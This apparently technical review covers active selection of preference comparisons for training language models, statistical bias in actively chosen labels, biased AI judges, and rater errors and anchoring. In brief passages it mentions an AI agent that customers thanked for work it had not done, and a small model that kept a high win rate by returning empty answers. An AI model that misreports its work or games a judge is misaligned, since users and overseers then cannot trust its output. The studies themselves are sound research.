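The accuracy of this calculation depends on the models in it. If every user liked A, none of the four models could represent this, and the estimated gain would still be zero. Some disagreement also becomes predictable when the learner can identify who is answering. If half the users want short answers and the learner can identify which half, it can predict better than chance whether a given user will like A. Liu and colleagues describe acquisition rules that choose the rater as well as the question, based on estimates of each rater's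 reliability.

Interpreting an answer also requires knowing what the rater paid attention to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which has robots learn from comparisons between two movements, defines the best query as the one whose answer is expected to provide the most information about the weights in the reward function. The method gives each feature of the movement a number for how much the person considers it, and leaves out features whose number is zero. If someone watched only whether the arm came near a vase, their answer provides no evidence about what speed they prefer, even if the two movements also differed in speed.

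### Rules for choosing a pair

For comparisons, the system has to pick two answers, and the rules in use favour very different pairs. Let *r* be the average score that the heads give an answer and *u* a margin of error based on how much they differ. Suppose a prompt has four candidates:

| Answer | Score *r* | Margin *u* |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| D | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| F | −2.0 | 0.3 |

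**Entropy** sampling picks the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50. Here it picks C and D, since the formula gives C a 55% chance of winning.

**Disagreement** sampling, also called infomax, picks the pair for which the heads' predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'} \operatorname{Var}_k\big[P_k(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Melikidze and colleagues approximate this with the range of probabilities that the margins allow. The range is widest for E and F, where E's chance of beating F could be from 55% to 98%. Both are poor answers that the model shouldn't give anyway.

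**Double Thompson sampling** picks one head at random and takes its favourite answer, then does the same with another random head:

$$y = \arg\max_{y_n} r_k(x,y_n), \qquad y' = \arg\max_{y_n} r_{k'}(x,y_n)$$

If both heads favour the same answer, the system draws again. The rule concentrates on answers that might be the best. In the example these are C and D, because the top of E's range is only 1.5.

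**Large-gap** rules pair a probably good answer with a probably bad one. DeltaUCB, one of two such rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduce, chooses the pair with the largest gap under the most favourable assumptions:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'} \big[r(y) + u(y)\big] - \big[r(y') - u(y')\big]$$

This picks C and F, with a gap of up to 5.5. The other rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random score for each answer from within its margin and takes the answer with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. It usually picks C and F too.

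There is a statistical reason to avoid comparing answers that differ greatly in quality. Liu and colleagues note that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that one answer wins. By this factor alone, a 50:50 comparison carries about 25 times as much information as one in which an answer has a 99% chance of winning.

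Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, develop the case for asking about near-ties. To get a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, they ask about the pair with the largest value of *w* − |*d*|, where *d* is the estimated difference in score between the two answers and *w* is its margin of error. A pair with a wide margin needs no more labels if its whole range favours the same answer. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true difference of 1 and the last has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, choosing by *w* alone takes about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it means asking about every pair until the hardest is settled. Choosing by *w* − |*d*| takes about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

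The proof assumes that no pair is an exact tie. An output like A, on which people are evenly split, could use up the budget without ever being settled, and *AERO* discards these comparisons. Zhao and Jun also leave open whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better language model.

### Three tests of active selection

The three studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
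|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained | 9 billion parameters | 8 billion | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Source of answers | The current policy | 30 other models | The current policy |
| Stand-in for the rater | Reward model trained on human feedback | Large language model | Six automatic judges |
| Selection rule | Disagreement | Several, with large-gap rules best | Entropy, then large gap |
| Main baseline | Offline training | Random and fixed pairings | Random choice with online training |

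Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma model on choices made by a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They measured success as the probability that the simulator preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts. In the offline baseline, the simulator compared only answers from the original model, and training began after all the comparisons had been collected.

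They also tested two versions without active selection. A periodic version trained a new model after every 25,600 comparisons, and an online version updated the model after every 64 but picked pairs at random. They plot results for all four systems and conclude that online learning and active selection each bring large gains. But the tenfold figure compares the complete system with offline training, so it doesn't measure the effect of active selection alone.

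In earlier online systems of this kind, performance collapsed after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the policy's training signal. Without the constant, the signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats its rival, minus 0.5, so an answer with an 80% chance gets +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. With a constant of 0.05, the signals would be +0.35 and −0.25. Part of the saving over offline training may depend on this constant, which is unrelated to the choice of questions people answer.

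The paper's best-known figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of each method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

Here *w* is the win rate after *n* comparisons, and *a* and *b* are constants. They then extended the curves until one million comparisons with the active system gave the same win rate as one billion with offline training. For this estimate to hold, the offline curve would have to keep its shape for 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment used. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison.

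The simulator was trained on data from real people, so it may reproduce some of their habits. But it chooses between outputs using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumes, and the same simulator gives the final grades. The experiment therefore can't show whether the saving would hold with raters whose choices follow another pattern, or whether people would prefer the resulting model.

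Melikidze and colleagues held more of the design fixed. Thirty models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered some 60,000 prompts. Each rule picked two answers per prompt, and a large language model scored both from 1 to 5 to decide which was better. They used the resulting pairs to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1 and the average quality of the answers in each pair.

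| Rule | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model | Quality of preferred answer | Quality of rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Disagreement | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS (large gap) | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB (large gap) | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Fixed large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

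For fine-tuning, disagreement and double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice, while the large-gap rules did far better. 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap comparisons worked better than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues attribute these results to how much the two answers in each pair differ. Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers but paired them with others almost as good, so the model had little to learn from the difference.

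More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice came from one of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, which measures preferences between chat answers. Scores on the other three also improved more with DRTS than with random choice. The evidence about reward models is weaker. In five repeat runs, the large-gap rules averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random choice at +0.278, though their gains in fine-tuning remained high, at +0.114 and +0.101.

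The method in the last row of the table uses no rater. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This gave the best fine-tuning result and the worst reward model. At least for DPO on common tasks, a reliable contrast between the answers seems to have mattered more than ratings of them. The success of large-gap rules is therefore poor evidence that they reveal what users want. The judge is also an imperfect substitute for people, since its choices matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time in one check.

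Oh and colleagues gave random choice a stronger position. Both of their methods trained online on answers from the current policy, with the same number of labels. The active method first picked the prompts with the highest estimated entropy:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y^{(m)} \mid x)$$

The method first chose prompts on which the model had high predictive entropy. Entropy is high when the model gives low probability to each of the *M* answers it has sampled, which usually means that it could have answered in many ways. From those prompts, the method took the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is based on how much more probable training has made each answer.

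The experiments compared active selection with random choice in 27 combinations of task, model and judge, with three runs for most of them. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 model as the judge. Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random choice.

Active selection did seem to prevent some collapses, in which a model loses general ability while its win rate stays high. In one case, a small model learned to return empty answers and still had a win rate above 70%. On a task about avoiding harm, random selection reduced Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, while active selection reduced it by almost nothing under either. The average loss exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection.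 Results vary so much between runs that a single collapsed run may account for many of these averages, so the evidence for a protective effect comes from only a handful of runs.

### Why the results differ

Different baselines probably explain much of the conflict between Asghari and colleagues and Oh and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving over offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues find no consistent gain over random choice in online training. A system could achieve the tenfold saving mainly by learning from its current answers. But the plots by Asghari and colleagues also show a benefit from active selection on top of online updating, so the baselines can't explain the whole conflict.

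The acquisition rule also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues changed only the rule, the fine-tuning gain rose from +0.016 to +0.127. But selecting for a large gap between answers isn't enough by itself, because Oh and colleagues also did this and gained little. Their answers all came from one small model, which may have offered less contrast than the 30 models Melikidze and colleagues used. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted their pool to its 15 largest models, the benefit of DRTS fell substantially. A mix of the five largest and five smallest did nearly as well as all 30.

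Results for "uncertainty-based selection" can also come from opposite rules. Oh and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest gap, a rule they adapted from a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues. *CoAct* (2026), which tests a way of dividing labelling between people and AI, uses the 2024 method as a baseline and describes it as choosing the pairs the model is least certain about.

Disagreement sampling worked for Asghari and colleagues but failed at fine-tuning for Melikidze and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups used the raters' answers differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the language model on the same pairs that disagreement sampling had selected. Asghari and colleagues used the answers to improve a reward model, then trained the policy partly on the pairs with the highest and lowest predicted scores. They could therefore ask raters about uncertain pairs and still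 train the policy on pairs with a large contrast.

Which comparisons help most also depends on what the reward model is used for. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) left the language model unchanged, had it write 100 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick one. Double Thompson sampling matched the results of 30,000 random comparisons with about a tenth as many. Disagreement sampling started well but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept selecting answers already known to be poor. Comparisons between strong answers help a system find the best of 100, though they were of little use for DPO.

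Changing the automatic judge that stands in for human raters can reverse whether active selection or random choice does better. On the harm-avoidance task, active selection had the higher average win rate for all three models when Beaver was the judge, although two of the differences were tiny. When GPT-5-mini was the judge, random choice had the higher average win rate for all three. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rates under GPT-5-mini were 85% with random choice and 66% with active selection. Replacing the automatic judge with people might also reverse the result.

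Model size is a weaker explanation. The models in the two favourable studies had 8 and 9 billion parameters, not much more than the largest model in the unfavourable study, which had 7 billion. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models may gain even less from active selection because they have already learned more, but none of the studies tested a model near the size of current leading systems.

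Random choice is also hard to beat outside language. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared it with disagreement sampling on 12 simulated control tasks. With the paper's proposed method, disagreement sampling did so much worse on two tasks that it looked unfavourable overall. The main experiments used error-free synthetic labels. The paper suggests that crowd labels are harder to learn from because they may mix several distinct preferences, and it leaves learning from multiple raters to future work.

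### What changes with real users

The twentyfold difference in computing time adds 172 seconds to each cycle, which is a lot when an automatic judge supplies the labels but may matter less when the rater is a person, such as a doctor. The amount of extra computing also depends on the method, since the ensemble of Asghari and colleagues adds few parameters to a system that was going to generate several answers anyway.

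Large-gap selection also has a drawback for whoever reads the answers, because it works by showing a poor answer next to a good one. In the data from Melikidze and colleagues, the answers that DRTS selected had an average quality of 3.36 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for random choice and 4.72 for double Thompson sampling. A paid rater can put up with poor answers, but a user of a live product wants help, so the rules that were best for fine-tuning would, by this measure, be among the worst to use there.

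In all three studies, every question also got an answer. Users of Google's Cider Chat rated only 0.6% of turns. If they responded to side-by-side choices at the same rate, 20,000 judgements would take about 3.3 million questions, and 200,000 would take 33 million. A tenfold saving would be valuable at that scale, but the system could choose only what to ask, not who would reply. The answers would also be about an unusual selection of outputs, which introduces another statistical bias.

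## How choosing the questions distorts the data

An acquisition rule favours outputs that are unusual in some way, so the labels it collects don't represent the model's ordinary outputs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. It is uncertain about 100 of them, and 40% of those contain an error. It is confident about the other 900, and 5% of those contain an error. That makes 40 + 45 = 85 errors, a rate of 8.5%. An active learner with a budget of 100 labels asks mostly about the uncertain outputs:

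| Group | Outputs | Labels | Errors found, on average | Outputs per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 100 | 80 | 32 | 1.25 |
| Confident | 900 | 20 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 33 | |

The raw labels show an error rate of 33%, almost four times the true rate, even though every label is correct. Weighting each group by its share of the outputs gives the true rate: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. Each label in the confident group then counts for 45 outputs.

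That makes the estimate depend heavily on luck. About 35% of the time, the 20 confident outputs will include no errors and the estimate will be close to 4%. If they include two, it will be about 13%. The typical error of the weighted estimate is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 100 outputs picked at random. The best split for measuring the error rate is the reverse of the learner's, with 20 uncertain outputs and 80 confident ones, and it would reduce the typical error to 2.3 points.

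### Weights for any acquisition rule

Most acquisition rules score outputs one by one instead of dividing them into two groups. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for this general case. Suppose a system labels *M* outputs from a pool of *N*, one at a time and without repeats. If it picked the *m*-th output with probability *q*<sub>m</sub>, and that output has a loss of *ℓ*<sub>m</sub> (for example, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise), the estimated average loss is

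$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{\rho_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here *ρ*<sub>m</sub> stands for (*N* − *m* + 1)*q*<sub>m</sub>. Since *N* − *m* + 1 outputs are left at step *m*, this is the ratio of the output's chance of selection to its chance under random choice. If the ratio is 1, the weight is also 1. With *N* = 1,000 and *M* = 100, a first pick that was twice as likely as under random choice gets a weight of 0.55, and one half as likely gets 1.90. The factor after the bracket is needed because the system can't pick the same output twice, so ordinary importance weights, 1/(*Nq*), would leave a bias.

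To use these weights, the system has to record the probability of asking each question at the time it asks. The weights correct only for how the system chose its questions, and not for users who stay silent, because nobody knows how likely each user was to answer.

Weighting can also increase precision. If each output's chance of selection were proportional to its loss, the estimate would be exact after any number of labels. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a second model can help guess them. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) favoured examples on which a second model's predictions differed from those of the model under test. Across four text-classification datasets, this reduced the estimate's error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one with 70 billion.

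Predictions from a model that takes little compute to run can also reduce the variance directly. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to label the whole pool, then adjusts each true loss according to how far its predicted loss is above or below the pool average. These adjustments average to zero over the pool, so even a biased predictor doesn't bias the estimate if the size of the adjustment is fixed beforehand. When the correlation between the original estimate and the correction is 0.8, an adjustment of the best size removes 64% of the variance, but too large an adjustment from a poor predictor increases it.

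### Errors the model makes with confidence

The weights remove the bias only if every output has some chance of selection. Many acquisition rules take only the outputs with the highest scores, so the rest have no chance. If the learner in the example asked only about uncertain outputs, the raw error rate would be 40% and the weighted one 4%. The weighted rate would be 4.5 percentage points too low because it would miss the 45 errors in the confident group, which are more than half of all the errors. Farquhar and colleagues show that, in general, the estimate falls short by the total loss on the excluded outputs, divided by *N*.

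These errors also persist in training. The model gets no label that contradicts its prediction, so it stays confident and the selection rule keeps skipping the same kind of output. *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library* (Atighehchian, Branchaud-Charron and Lacoste, 2020) notes that deep networks are often overconfident. An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members disagree. If they all wrongly predict that people will like a certain kind of answer, disagreement sampling won't select those answers for rating, and training will move the policy towards them.

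One remedy is to pick some questions at random. Farquhar and colleagues suggest doing so with a small probability *ε* and following the acquisition rule otherwise. *Active learning using region-based sampling* (2023) describes an algorithm that makes a random "background" query alongside each query near an uncertain point. Random picks give every output a chance of being chosen, but, like random audit samples, they find rare errors slowly. An error that affects one confident output in 1,000 takes about 1,000 random questions to find. When such an error turns up, it has a large effect on the estimate. With *ε* = 0.1 in the pool above, an output that only a random pick could reach gets a weight of about 9.

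The second model that Berrada and colleagues use is a more direct way to find confident errors, because it can disagree with the model being tested. This requires the two models to make different mistakes. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, a small Gemma model was particularly good at guiding tests of Llama models, and Berrada and colleagues see this as a benefit of using a different model family.

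### When the bias helps training

A biased selection of examples can still produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues compared training with and without their weights. When they fitted a straight line to curved data, the unusual points that active learning had chosen pulled the line towards them, and weighting brought it back close to the line fitted to the full pool. But when they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, weighting made it slightly less accurate on new images.

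Their explanation is that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so its training loss is too low an estimate of its loss on new examples. Actively chosen examples are harder than average, which pushes the estimate too high. In the digit experiment the two effects were about the same size, and weighting removed only the second. On a second dataset, of clothing images, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, so correcting the bias made little difference.

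An error rate or approval rate should be weighted to correct for selection bias, because there is no training error to offset that bias. Whether to weight the training data depends on how flexible the model is and how much it overfits. These experiments used small image classifiers, so they are only weak evidence about training a language model on preferences.

### Ambiguous and mislabelled items

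A model can also be uncertain about an output because the question has no clear answer or is beyond the model's ability. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found in *Mind Your Outliers!* that such examples could cancel the benefit of active learning. They tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Across five models and four datasets, active selection did no better than random choice overall and sometimes did worse.

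To find out why active learning failed, Karamcheti and colleagues trained models on the whole pool and tracked each model's confidence in the correct answer. For 25–30% of the examples, confidence stayed low throughout training. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture or knowing something the picture didn't show. Others had several right answers, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. The active methods picked many of these examples early on. When the researchers removed half the pool, consisting mainly of such examples, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing 10% helped much less. These examples explain the failure, but removing them isn't a practical remedy because identifying them required labels for the whole pool.

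Information gain also failed here, although it is meant to avoid ambiguous outputs. Models that can't learn the skill a question requires may keep disagreeing about it no matter how many labels they get.

Wrong labels can also remove the benefit. Atighehchian and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs and deliberately shuffled some of the labels. The table shows the loss on new photographs, where lower is better:

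| Labels collected | Shuffled | Information gain | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 20,000 | None | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

With 10% of labels shuffled, active learning based on information gain lost its early lead over random choice but regained it by 20,000 labels. Entropy sampling, another active learning rule, stayed ahead of random choice throughout.

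Wrong labels can do more damage to measurement. Berrada and colleagues' method failed in one test on film-review sentences, where the same 70-billion-parameter model was both the model under test and the guide. The model gave the recorded label a probability below 5% for 136 sentences, and 67% of those labels were wrong. Removing all 136 sentences fixed the problem. The method probably failed because the guide scored these sentences as easy, which gave them a low chance of selection and a large weight, and a wrong label then looked like a serious error by the model.

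Removing suspicious examples also hides the model's own errors. Roughly 45 of the 136 labels weren't wrong, and the model was probably confidently mistaken on those sentences. It is safer to have a person check the suspicious labels. *ActiveAED* (Weber and Plank, 2023) sends the 50 most suspicious labels to an annotator, retrains the error detector on the corrected data and repeats. This found errors more accurately than three existing methods on seven of eight datasets, although the annotator was simulated and always knew the right label.

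### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Developers can save money by having an AI judge label most comparisons and people label only a few. The judge's ratings may be biased relative to people's, and the choice of questions can increase the average bias. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 10 percentage points on coding prompts and underrates them by 10 points on writing prompts. In an even mix the errors cancel, so a check against human ratings finds no average bias. If the rule for choosing questions takes 80% from coding and the rest from writing, the judge overrates long answers by an average of 6 points.

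In September 2026, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, proposed choosing comparisons in a way that allows for this bias. They assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the judge's choices contain an extra term:

$$P_{\text{human}} = \sigma(X\theta), \qquad P_{\text{judge}} = \sigma(X\theta + Wa)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic function. *X* is the difference between two answers in something people may value, such as accuracy, and *θ* is how much they value it. *W* is the difference in something that sways the judge, such as length, and *a* is the strength of that bias. The full method uses several features of each kind.

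One of their proofs uses two types of comparison. With accuracy and length as the features, and one set of numbers filled in, they look like this:

| Type | Accuracy difference, *X* | Length difference, *W* | What the judge's choices reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4*θ* + 2*a* |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 2*θ* − 4*a* |

A rule that ignores the bias selects only type 1 comparisons, where the accuracy difference is larger. But in type 1 the more accurate answer is also the longer one. If the judge's choices show that 4*θ* + 2*a* = 4, people could value accuracy and have an unbiased judge (*θ* = 1, *a* = 0), or they could be indifferent to accuracy and have a judge who likes long answers (*θ* = 0, *a* = 2). Type 2 labels can distinguish these cases, which more type 1 labels can't, because in type 2 the more accurate answer is the shorter one.

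The proposed correction, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), chooses comparisons by how much they would reveal about people's preferences after allowing for uncertainty about the judge's bias. With one feature of each kind, this is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - \frac{C^2}{D}$$

*A* is the information about *θ* if the bias were known, *D* is the information about the bias, and *C* measures how much the two overlap. For *θ* and *a* near zero, asking only about type 1 gives 4 − 2²/1 = 0 per judge label. NAOD asks about type 1 two-thirds of the time and type 2 one-third, which gives 3 − (2/3)²/2, or about 2.8. The full method also prioritizes errors in *θ* that would change the policy's answers.

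Du and colleagues tested the method on archived votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, with labels from 17 AI judges. Each run used 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret measures how far the resulting policy is from one based on a reference model of human preferences:

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
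|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal, a standard information rule | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Entropy sampling did worse than collecting no new labels. The bias adjustment reduced regret by 29%, but predictions of human choices were only 0.05 percentage points more accurate with NAOD than with random selection, a difference that could be due to chance. The advantage over D-optimal selection also disappeared with at least 256 human labels and 1,024 judge labels. The evidence that people would notice an improvement is therefore weak.

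The method also needs data to learn the judge's bias from. The Arena test used 8,575 earlier comparisons labelled by both humans and the judge, which didn't count towards the budgets. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, NAOD did worse than the unadjusted version when it had 240 earlier human–judge pairs, about as well with 960, and better with 1,920.

A poor model of the bias can also greatly increase the loss. In another simulation, leaving the bias out of the model raised the loss from 0.7 to 27.6, although that model predicted a loss of only 0.4. A model flexible enough to attribute all of the judge's choices to bias had a loss of 4.0, because the judge's labels then provided no information about what people prefer.

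## Honest mistakes and missing knowledge in ratings

Like AI judges, people who rate sincerely sometimes give wrong labels. Some press the wrong button or misread an answer, while others judge carefully but don't know enough to see what is wrong. Collecting more ratings can make up for random slips, but the number needed rises steeply as slips become more frequent.

### The price of random mistakes

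Count a plus as +1 and a minus as −1, and let *m* be the average rating an output would get if nobody slipped. If each rating has a chance *η* of flipping to the opposite sign, the average becomes

$$(1-\eta)\,m + \eta\,(-m) = (1-2\eta)\,m$$

The flips shrink the signal by a factor of 1 − 2*η*. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, they hardly change the spread of individual ratings, so the typical error of an average of *n* ratings stays at about 1/√*n*. To keep the same ratio of signal to error, *n* therefore has to grow by 1/(1 − 2*η*)²:

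| Ratings flipped | Signal left | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.56 times as many |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.78 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

Suppose 60% of careful raters would prefer one answer to another, so the gap *m* between the two shares is 0.2. With 100 ratings, the typical error in the measured gap is 0.1, half the gap itself. If 30% of ratings are mistakenly reversed, only 54% of the recorded choices favour the better answer and the gap falls to 0.08. It then takes 625 ratings to bring the typical error down to half the gap again.

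Random rating errors don't change which answer wins in the long run as long as fewer than half the ratings flip, but one-sided errors can. Suppose version A of a chatbot is right 80% of the time and makes obvious errors, while version B is right 70% of the time but raters overlook two-thirds of its errors. Raters then approve 80% of A's answers and 90% of B's (the 70% that are right plus the 20% whose errors they miss). B's lead is about twice its standard error with 100 ratings of each version and about 20 times with 10,000, so collecting more ratings makes the wrong result look more certain. Flipping 30% of the ratings at random would instead have narrowed A's true lead from 10 points to 4, leaving A ahead.

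### Answers that raters can't check

One sign of shared errors is that pooling ratings helps less than it should. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If each rater independently had that chance of being right about every sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time. Ties, which counted as "inaccurate", may explain part of the shortfall, but some sentences probably misled most raters.

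How often raters catch an error can depend heavily on the knowledge needed to spot it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, with errors planted by the researchers. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared on every screen. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that task difficulty may have limited accuracy more than motivation did, though the bonus was also small. The experiment used only ten tables, so the exact percentages may depend on the examples.

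Raters who can't check an answer may rely on how it sounds. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Sometimes raters can't see the evidence, like Kongsilp's simulated customers, who thanked an agent for work it hadn't done.

### Politeness, fatigue and mood

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that norms of politeness can soften a negative opinion and make it harder to infer from text. One user quoted in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which praises an answer that had stopped too soon. Only 5 of the 443 user messages labelled by hand in that study fitted more than one category of feedback. That count can't include people who were too polite to complain at all, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem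 is.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that labelling gets worse over a long task. The study followed three students who judged the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were labelling without much thought. Tweet length had almost no effect on agreement, and the students had sped up well before agreement dropped sharply.

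The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. But the later batches took longer and coincided with tests and deadlines, so the study can't separate fatigue from other pressures or from a gradual change in standards. High agreement also doesn't show that labels are accurate, since three tired people might all choose "neutral". *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes choosing annotators according to their mood and fatigue, but it tests this on simulated annotators, so it assumes these effects rather than measuring them.

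*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that strain could also change what people prefer, and hypothesises that raters under sustained distress come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This is untested, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content rather than compare chatbot answers. A direct test would check whether the preference grows with a rater's exposure to distressing material, but that requires records only the companies hold.

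If the hypothesis is right and a share *f* of ratings comes from people whose preferences have shifted by *δ*, the overall preference moves by *fδ*. A shift of 15 points in a fifth of the ratings moves the total by 3 points. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also make similar errors, so their ratings contain less independent information than their number suggests. For groups of *n* raters whose ratings have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of ratings is the actual number divided by

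$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 ratings are worth only about 48 independent ones.

Training can then enlarge the shift. If the reward model raises one answer's score relative to another's by Δ*r*, an ideally trained policy multiplies the odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by *e*<sup>Δ*r*/*λ*</sup>, where *λ* is the strength of the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. A move from 50% to 53% corresponds to a Δ*r* of about 0.12, which would make the odds 3.3 times as high if *λ* were 0.1.

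### Ratings made after seeing a suggestion

People who see a suggested answer before giving their own tend to move towards it, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in an experiment with 410 online workers, who mostly labelled the themes of quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Majorities chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when workers couldn't see them and 81–87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

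The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. F1 combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with the majority labels from unassisted workers, and 0.79 when compared with those from assisted workers. The workers felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster. Because the themes are open to interpretation, the experiment shows how much the labels changed, but not whether they became less accurate.

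Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used questions with known answers. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on nearly 4,000 questions, on subjects such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans. One form of help showed up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, with reasons. The other had Gemini divide the task into parts and fill in the answers it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters:

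| Help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Change on questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | |
| Candidates from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Parts filled in by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors, which are the most important ones for feedback to catch. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. They also defined the model's errors by its separate benchmark answers, which may not have been the suggestions raters saw.

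Extra work can also discourage raters from disagreeing. Beck and colleagues required half their workers to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers marked fewer figures as wrong, including fewer correct ones, so their accuracy didn't fall. Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. Everyone in the experiment saw a suggested figure, so it can't show how well they would have done without one.

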